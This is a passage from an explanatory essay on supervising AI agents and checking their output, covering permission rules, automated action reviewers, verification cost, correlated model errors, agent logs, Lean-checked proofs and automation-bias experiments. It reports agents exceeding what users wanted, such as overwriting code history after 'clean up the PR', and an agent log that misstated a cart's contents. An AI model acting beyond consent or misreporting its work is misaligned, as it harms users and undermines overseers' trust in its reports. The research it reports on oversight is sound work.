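The rules protected people least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left them to decide during the day. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who decided everything one by one. Yan could not establish why they approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already been careful. They reported feeling as much in control as the other participants.

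Choosing "never" more often would have blocked more actions that people needed. The "never" rules they did set blocked 11 such actions, because categories like "spending money" covered both the airport ride they had asked for and the lounge pass they hadn't. Nothing they had asked for required private information, so they could have chosen "never" for that category without blocking anything they needed, but only 10 of 35 people did.

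This was a simulation with no real money or messages, and participants had to write rules without knowing what would come up that day. Someone who sets limits for a single task knows more about what the agent will need. The daughter can see that sorting appointment emails doesn't require her bank account, so she can leave it unconnected without having to consider next week's tasks. Yan didn't test limits of this kind, but they avoid the uncertainty that tempts people to choose "ask".

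### What the settings can't supply

Much of this work no longer needs the user. A developer can ship an agent with network access turned off, an employer can restrict which folders it can reach, and an automated check can review its actions. Anthropic made such a check the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October announced that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between answering many prompts and trusting an automated reviewer they had little or no control over.

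These checks have trouble judging what the user has agreed to. Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it let 17% of them through. In most of the misses they examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, and the check treated this as consent to overwrite the code's history. The engineers wrote that the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

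A user can reduce such errors by saying what she means, but a check can be based only on her words and the agent's actions. If the daughter writes "deal with the clinic", that phrase doesn't show whether she would accept an appointment on her mother's birthday.

The user may also be the only one who knows which actions can't be undone. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude rated 0.8% as irreversible, few enough for many people to approve by hand. Sending an email to a customer was one example. But the rating depends on what is visible in the agent's work. Software can detect a command that permanently deletes a photo, but not that the photo was the only copy.

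Sometimes the user can make an action reversible before the agent starts. One programmer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed keeps backups to recover from mistakes, and prefers to delete files personally. The daughter can also back up her photos, but a backup wouldn't help if the assistant told a cousin about the falls.

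## Checking an output before relying on it

Limits on an agent reduce the damage it can do, but they don't show whether its answer is right. *Verification* means checking an output against something other than the model's own assurance. Few people have time to verify everything a model writes, so the user has to choose what to check and when to stop.

### How to check an answer

Suppose the assistant tells the pharmacist that her patient qualifies for 2.5 mg of apixaban twice a day and should not take it with ketoconazole. It adds two paragraphs on how the drug works. She can check the answer in four steps:

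1. Pick out the claims on which the decision turns. Here they are the patient's age and weight, the 60 kg limit and the warning about ketoconazole. The paragraphs on how the drug works could be wrong without changing the dose.
2. Check each of these claims against a source the model did not write. She reads the weight off the scales and the limit off the label itself. A passage that the assistant quotes from the label doesn't count, because the model may have misquoted it.
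3. Test whatever can be run. If the assistant has also written a spreadsheet that applies the rule to the whole ward, she can enter cases whose answers she knows. An 80-year-old with a creatinine of 1.0 should get 2.5 mg at exactly 60 kg and 5 mg at 61 kg.
4. Record what was not checked. A note such as "weight and label checked, haven't asked about non-prescription medicines" shows the next person where to look.

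An answer that comes with references still needs the second step. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 1,042 legal questions. In a sample of the written answers, only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The rest were the wrong provision or didn't exist, a problem that has already caught out many lawyers. A direct, relevant-sounding reply wasn't a good sign either, since the models that scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness.

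A genuine source may also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) gives an example in which a summary of sworn testimony valued a life insurance policy at $10 million. The transcript contained that figure but did not mention life insurance. A reader who only checked that the cited page existed, or searched it for the figure, would have missed the error.

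### When a check is worth its cost

A check pays when

*chance of an error × loss if nobody notices it × chance that the check catches it > cost of the check*

In a hypothetical example, a shop owner has a model draft an order to a supplier, with a 2% chance of a serious error that would cost $5,000. An employee can check the order in half an hour, which costs $30, and would catch 80% of such errors. The check saves 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.8 = $80 on average, so it is worth making. If the error would cost only $500, the check would save $8 on average, which is less than it costs.

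| Chance of error | Loss | Average saving from the check | Worth $30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $5,000 | $80 | Yes |
| 2% | $500 | $8 | No |
| 0.2% | $5,000 | $8 | No |
| 0.2% | $50,000 | $80 | Yes |

When the error rate falls tenfold, the saving from checking falls tenfold too. At a 2% error rate, the $30 check is worthwhile if an error would cost more than $1,875, but at 0.2% the error would have to cost more than $18,750. People who check less as models improve may therefore be acting sensibly. They may also start giving the model larger orders, in which case the old check becomes worthwhile again. A cheaper check can remain worthwhile even at the lower error rate. If the employee spends two minutes checking the quantities and delivery address, at a cost of $2, and catches half of the errors, the check still saves $5 on average.

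The error rate is the hardest figure to estimate. A developer's published average may come from much easier questions than the user's, and experience accumulates slowly. At a rate of 0.2%, the employee would find about one error in 500 orders even if she caught them all. The rule also leaves out the time lost to false alarms. The calculation has to include harm to people other than the person checking, such as the patient who could have a bleed if the pharmacist skips the ten-minute check. The rule still helps to rank the checks, even though nobody can put a convincing price on a stroke. Reading the scales comes first because it takes a minute and could change the dose.

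### Why the checker should make different mistakes

The chance of catching an error depends on who or what checks the answers. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong. A checker who misses a fifth of the errors leaves 1% of the answers wrong. If the model reviews its own answers and misses four fifths of its errors, 4% are still wrong.

Asking the model to look again costs almost nothing, so it can still be worth doing. In the shop owner's case, catching a fifth of the errors would save $20 on average. The danger is letting this replace the employee's check, which would still save $64 if she caught 80% of the remaining errors.

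Models seem to be poor at finding their own mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models treat the same error in their own output and in text from an outside source. On average, models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors that they could correct when someone else appeared to have made them. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figure was 41.4%. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that a model was more likely to openly reject a wrong claim when the claim was moved, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to an outside source. Telling the model to distrust itself did not have this effect. A user who wants a model to review its own answer might therefore do better to paste it into a new conversation without saying where it came from, although neither study tested exactly that.

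A different model is usually a better reviewer than the one that wrote the answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models judge their own and one another's solutions on nine sets of problems. They calculated how much accuracy would rise if the solver kept trying until the reviewer accepted an answer. The gain was smallest when a model reviewed itself and largest when the reviewer came from another model family, with the largest gains in mathematics and logic. But the reviewer also has to be good enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on very difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble finding errors in the answers of two stronger models. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may review themselves better.

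### How far models share their errors

Two models from different companies may still make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

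Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, two of them would both be wrong on fewer than 1% of the pairs, but it happened 7.7 times as often as that. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

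*n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4*

Three models that agree thus provide little more evidence than one model alone. These figures imply that when one of the models is wrong, another is wrong too about six times in ten. A second model that missed six errors in ten would only reduce the 5% error rate in the earlier example to 3%. The true overlap may be smaller, because choosing the better response is partly a matter of taste, and a faulty answer key would make all three models look wrong together.

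Polling more models doesn't necessarily help. On the multiple-choice part of the Colombian law test, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Some weak models lowered the majority's score. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a user looking at the 15 answers would have had no way to tell which answer was right.

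*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence for consulting several models. Four models from different developers solved the same problems without seeing one another's work. They never all gave the same wrong answer on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, but they did on 3% of a set of graduate-level science questions and 14.3% of a broad multiple-choice test. In one experiment with 30 of the contest problems, the answer that most models favoured was right 57% of the time, compared with 30% when a single model scored its own attempts and chose the best.

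These results are reasonably consistent. The answer to a contest problem can be any of hundreds of numbers, so models that make mistakes independently will rarely give the same wrong answer. They often will when there are only a few options, as on a multiple-choice test or in a choice between two responses. The apixaban question is closer to a multiple-choice test, since the plausible answers are 2.5 mg and 5 mg.

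Agreement between models means even less on matters of judgment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had three models rate how significant the points in scientific peer reviews were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored between 0.83 and 0.88 with one another but only 0.43 to 0.55 with human experts. The experts agreed with one another no better than they did with the models, so the models' ratings weren't necessarily wrong, but they evidently reflected a common standard that the experts didn't share.

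A user can't easily pick models that err independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that pairs of models shared fewer failures when the patterns in their writing differed more. But the relationship was modest, and measuring it takes a compression program and thousands of responses. A more practical check is to have a second model answer the question without seeing the first model's answer. If the two disagree, at least one is wrong and the user knows to look further. An important claim still needs a source even if they agree.

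### Checking what an agent did

An agent produces a record of its steps as well as an answer, and the record should make the answer easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of how people use such records. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions and screenshots.

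In one study, participants gave an AI agent three tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct figure. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but a few seconds spent looking in the cart would have shown that it held only two.

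The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Perhaps more usefully, what participants wrote about their mistakes shows that they often accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

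In the last study, 12 new participants judged the agent's answers using either the ordinary record or an improved display, which combined the checklist with links to the relevant text and screenshots.

| | Ordinary record | Improved display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

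The difference in accuracy was two judgments out of 48, too few to show an improvement. Participants worked faster with the better display, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The checklist may explain this overconfidence. The researchers filled it in from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent had reported meeting it, even if it hadn't. The display made the agent's account easier to read but added no independent evidence. The study had few participants, so a larger one could still find a gain or a loss in accuracy. Participants could also use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

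*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) helps to explain when such aids work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. They argued that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. An explanation that took as much effort to follow as the maze did little to reduce it. By that standard, a page of an agent's reasoning often helps the user little, and a link to the aquarium's price list would help more.

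### When checking means doing the work again

Some tasks may have no quick way to check the output, as Relins and Birks (2026) argue about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Older AI tools in police work gave a score or a match, such as the probability that someone would reoffend. An officer could combine that with what she knew about the case, without checking how the tool had worked it out. A general-purpose model writes the analysis itself, for instance a summary of witness statements with an assessment of the risk. To find an error in it, the officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case she didn't need the model, or work it out herself, in which case "meaningful verification means replicating the very work the system was introduced to perform". Relins and Birks conclude that a police force cannot have both the time savings and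 the human check, and they call for a pause in operational use until there is better evidence.

They also doubt that a force can reserve careful checking for high-stakes cases. An incident summary looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether a child is in danger, so when the check is due, nobody knows the loss that the cost rule depends on. The summary could at least carry a note listing what nobody has checked, but the supervisor would have to read it and have time to act on it.

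The argument is strong for open-ended analysis but doesn't cover all work with general-purpose models, because many results are much easier to check than to produce. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve. Finding every mention of a car in 300 pages of testimony takes hours, but reading the ten passages that a model has found takes minutes. Farzi and colleagues built a prototype around this difference. It extracts facts from depositions, which average about 3,760 lines in their collection, and links each fact to a page and line so that a lawyer can click through to the passage behind it. They didn't test whether lawyers catch more errors this way.

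Relins and Birks are largely right about omissions, because such links only help an officer check what a summary contains. The prototype also lists facts missing from the summary, but a model compiled that list, so a threat that the model overlooked in the transcript would be missing from both the summary and the list. An officer who needs to be sure that a statement contains no threat has to read the statement.

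An officer can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for something easier to check. Instead of requesting a risk assessment, she could ask for every passage that mentions violence, money or the children, with line numbers, and assess the risk herself. This saves less time than intended, but it is still quicker than searching unaided.

Even redoing an analysis may not show whether it was right. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed the same data to answer the same research questions and reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each. For 31 of those analyses, at least two reviewers found no major error. The agents had made different but defensible choices. A user who relies on a single analysis may never learn that an equally sound one reaches the opposite conclusion.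 It is more useful to ask which choices the result depends on and to have the analysis rerun with those choices changed.

Reproducing an analysis requires more than its code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate scientific research and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. Even a program that passes its automatic tests may be unfit for use, as was often the case in a study cited by Relins and Birks.

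### What a proof checker takes over

Mathematicians have gone furthest in delegating verification to software. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its *kernel*, a small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows.

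In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, far more than any referee could read. The Lean community confirmed the result the next day.

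*黎曼猜想证明获认证* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes how people checked the proof. Dozens of them compiled the code and got identical results. Several other checkers besides Lean's own kernel also accepted the proof. Different teams had written these checkers in different programming languages, which makes them independent in a way that three chatbots are not. Using several checkers guards against a fault in any one of them, such as the bug that Lean's kernel had recently had.

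None of these programs could establish that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists in Lean and in number theory read the formal statement and confirmed that it matched the usual one. Two separate tools then checked that Alpöge's final theorem was identical to that statement. The statement is only a few lines long, so reading it is much less work than reading the proof, but it can't be skipped. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone can redefine the whole numbers in Lean and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

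Mismatches also arise without any trickery. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard examined a large collection of AI-written papers that OpenAI had released in October. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

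A formal proof may also differ from the written one it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds, but a mathematician who wants to build on the written argument can't assume that Lean has checked it. The paper also proves that no general procedure can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, though people can still agree on what a particular statement means.

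Verifying a paper in Lean no longer requires a team of specialists. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now do it. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) has the model write the code but advises mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements themselves. A certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but it "does not say that the statement means what you think it means". For example, if the model accidentally writes assumptions that contradict one another, Lean will accept any conclusion.

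Other people can confirm the statement of a famous problem because the question is widely known, but when a mathematician needs a lemma for her own work, she may be the only person who knows what she meant to ask. The pharmacist is in a similar position. A software company could prove that its dose calculator applies the apixaban rule for atrial fibrillation without error, but the calculator will still give the wrong dose if her patient is taking the drug for a new clot in the leg.

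## How often people follow wrong advice

Most AI answers come without anything like a proof checker, so it is often up to the reader to notice when one is wrong. Researchers study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow the wrong advice.

In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had produced the suggestions, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results:

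| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares good suggestions with bad ones, so part of each gap comes from the good ones helping people. Experience clearly protected the radiologists somewhat, but even the most experienced got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

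Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers typically found 71% when working alone and 39% with the prompts. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose many cases the AI got wrong.

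### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o or ignore them. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six.

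Graders who didn't know which group a physician belonged to scored the physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. The physician's first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

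The loss on the affected cases was probably larger than these averages show. If the scores cover all six cases and both groups did equally well on the three without errors, the planted errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the recommendations, so the effect on those who did must have been larger still.

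Sánchez points out that every participant in the trial had taken the training course, so the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Would wrong advice from a person do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial, that any false information would have this effect. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also be misled, but that wouldn't be called automation bias. The trial can't rule this out because both groups got their advice from a chatbot, and only the accuracy of the advice differed.

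To settle the matter, the researchers would need two more groups. One would receive the same planted errors, word for word, under the name of a human colleague, and the other would receive the unaltered recommendations under that name. The part of the harm that is due to automation would then be

*(loss from wrong advice labelled as AI) − (loss from wrong advice labelled as human)*

If this were zero, the objection would be right. A group that received no advice would also show how much of the 11.6-point gap came from the harm of bad advice and how much from the lack of good advice.

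In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) had already run an experiment of this kind, giving physicians who were reading X-rays the same advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount under either label, which supports the objection.

A chatbot differs from a colleague in more than its label, because it also argues fluently and at length. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them by text message with an adviser. Each adviser argued for an assigned answer, which could be right or wrong. In one of the paper's four experiments, some advisers were language models and others were fellow participants. People went along with the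 language models 83% of the time and with the humans 65%. The humans were strangers with no particular expertise, so a respected colleague might have been more persuasive than either.

The objection therefore seems right about the label, but chatbots may still be more persuasive than many people because of how they argue. The name of the error makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for prevention, because a physician who has learned only to distrust machines will still be misled by a wrong referral letter.

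### Puzzles with a faulty chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three much larger experiments, with 1,372 participants in all, that used puzzles instead of patients. Each participant answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

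Participants with AI access could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to a random selection of the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. In the first study, 121 people worked without the chatbot and answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. The 238 people with access answered 71.0% correctly when the chatbot gave the right answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one. They were also about 12 points more confident, on a 100-point scale, than the people working alone, although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

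Across all three studies, people followed the faulty answers 73.2% of the time. In 19.7% of cases they rejected the faulty answer and got the question right, and in 7.1% they rejected it and were still wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives a figure of 80%, which matches the 79.8% in the first study. All these percentages exclude the nearly half of questions on which a participant never opened the chat.

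Even 73% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people give the same faulty answers anyway. Someone who already thought the ball cost 10 cents and then read that in the chat counts as having followed it. Comparing participants with people who worked alone avoids this problem. In the first study, a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points relative to working alone. Participants consulted it on 53% of those questions, so the loss was perhaps 27 points on the questions where they consulted it.

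In the second study, some people had 30 seconds to answer each question. In the third, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The table shows the share of correct answers. The figures with the chatbot are for people who consulted it at least twice, and the figures without it come from one question that every participant answered alone.

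| Condition | Working alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Second study, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| Third study, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Third study, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy everywhere, but it didn't make people follow faulty answers more often. They followed 72.3% of them under time pressure and 74.6% without it. When they rejected a faulty answer under time pressure, they were less likely to find the right one because they had less time to work it out themselves.

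Rewards and feedback together raised the share of faulty answers that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also accepted slightly more of the correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed more than half of the faulty answers.

Shaw and Nave didn't test rewards and feedback separately, but other experiments suggest that feedback matters more. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that was always wrong 48%. Students in an earlier test had answered only 47% of these two-option questions correctly, so participants had little knowledge of their own with which to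 judge the arguments.

Paying people to be accurate seems to help less on its own. The Next Web describes an experiment by Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi, who asked people about visual details in films. One question was which colour a team wore in *Bend It Like Beckham*. For the experiment, they deliberately chose a model that usually gets such questions wrong. When people had access to it, their accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, their confidence rose from 30% to 76%, and the share of "I don't know" answers dropped from 44% to 3%. Paying them for accuracy raised it only from 9% to 16%.

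### Good advice that people turn down

People also reject or ignore advice that would have helped them. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases using either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

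Physicians in the trial gained almost nothing from access to GPT-4, even though it did much better than they did when researchers wrote the prompts. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked poor questions and never seen GPT-4's better answers. The trial didn't measure which of these happened, so it is only partial evidence that people trust AI too little.

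*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence. In the study, 46 physicians, nearly all of them qualified or trainee dermatologists, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then read the answer of an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own. CORA looked up medical texts and used Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, to write its answers. The study did not plant any errors in them.

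The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's advice. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. The study had no comparison group that reviewed its answers without CORA, and some physicians might have corrected themselves that way.

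Looking at the cited sources strongly influenced whether physicians accepted CORA's answer, and could lead them to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. But physicians who saw no support also rejected two thirds of the correct answers that would have helped them.

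Specialists may discount AI advice in particular. In Gaube and colleagues' X-ray experiment, the specialists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it was labeled as coming from an AI. A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found almost no such difference among physicians from other fields. They were more accurate when correct advice was labeled as coming from an AI than when it was labeled as coming from a human.

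The same group of people can trust AI too much and too little. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.5% of the right ones, although they learned after each case whether the recommendation had been correct. On average, they reported less trust in the wrong recommendations. The study had no group without AI and relied on participants' own statements that they were clinicians.

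### Are people and AI better together?

Someone who follows some bad advice and rejects some good advice may still do better with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together.

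The experiments covered tasks as different as classifying images and predicting house prices, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g = (average result of the combination − average result of the better party alone) / standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary, and the full formula for *g* also corrects slightly for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means the person and the AI together scored 2.3 points lower than the better of the two did alone.

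| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against the better party alone, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |
| Combination against people alone, all experiments | +0.64 |

On average, AI helped people, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the experiments, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and the two together 69%. But when the task was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

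Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can often see that a suggested species is impossible, but a person who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has no good basis for rejecting the AI's answer. The experiments didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results from the physicians and the puzzles.

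These experiments mostly tested older systems that gave a prediction, not chatbots. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the experiments. About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. Combinations of people and AI did better at creating things such as text or images, with an average *g* of +0.19, but there were too few results to be confident that this gain was real. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any single task.

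AI systems now outperform people on many more tasks than they did in 2023, so the experiments where AI did better than people have become more relevant. But in those experiments people still did much better with AI than without it (*g* = +0.74). They did worse only when compared with letting the AI decide alone, which isn't always possible.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful reading of the same experiments in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. In this reanalysis, first posted in December 2025, they checked all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis for whether participants had a chance to learn, and found that participants usually didn't. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included a condition with such feedback.

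Participants working with an AI slightly outperformed the better of the two working alone when they got feedback (*g* = +0.12), and did worse than it when they didn't (−0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for the difference between them was weak. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without). Explanations may help only after people have learned from feedback when to believe them.

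None of the experiments in the 74 papers assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Jones and colleagues did vary feedback, and their results support the idea that people need to find out when they were wrong. But participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study got feedback after every case and still accepted half of the bad recommendations. Those cases had little in common, and learning that a chatbot was wrong about one patient's rash may not help much in judging its advice on another patient's chest pain.

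### What planted errors can show

In most of these experiments, people received wrong advice far more often than they would from a current model. The table shows the share of wrong advice that people followed and the share of right advice that they rejected.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice followed | Right advice turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first study | About half | 79.8% | 7.3% |
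| Shaw and Nave, third study, reward and feedback | About half | 57.7% | 7.8% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | 16.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 35.4% | 35.7% |

The 12.5% for Chanda and colleagues follows from their published counts. Their other two percentages cover only cases where following the advice would have changed whether the physician was right, so they aren't strictly comparable with those in the rows above.

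Researchers plant errors so that each participant sees enough of them in a manageable number of cases. If only 2% of the suggestions in the mammogram experiment had been wrong, each radiologist would have seen an average of fewer than one wrong suggestion among 40 images. Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 600 images per radiologist to include 12 wrong suggestions. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the 2026 successor to the Pakistani trial, tested a remedy with the newer ChatGPT-5.1 and still planted errors in three of its six cases.

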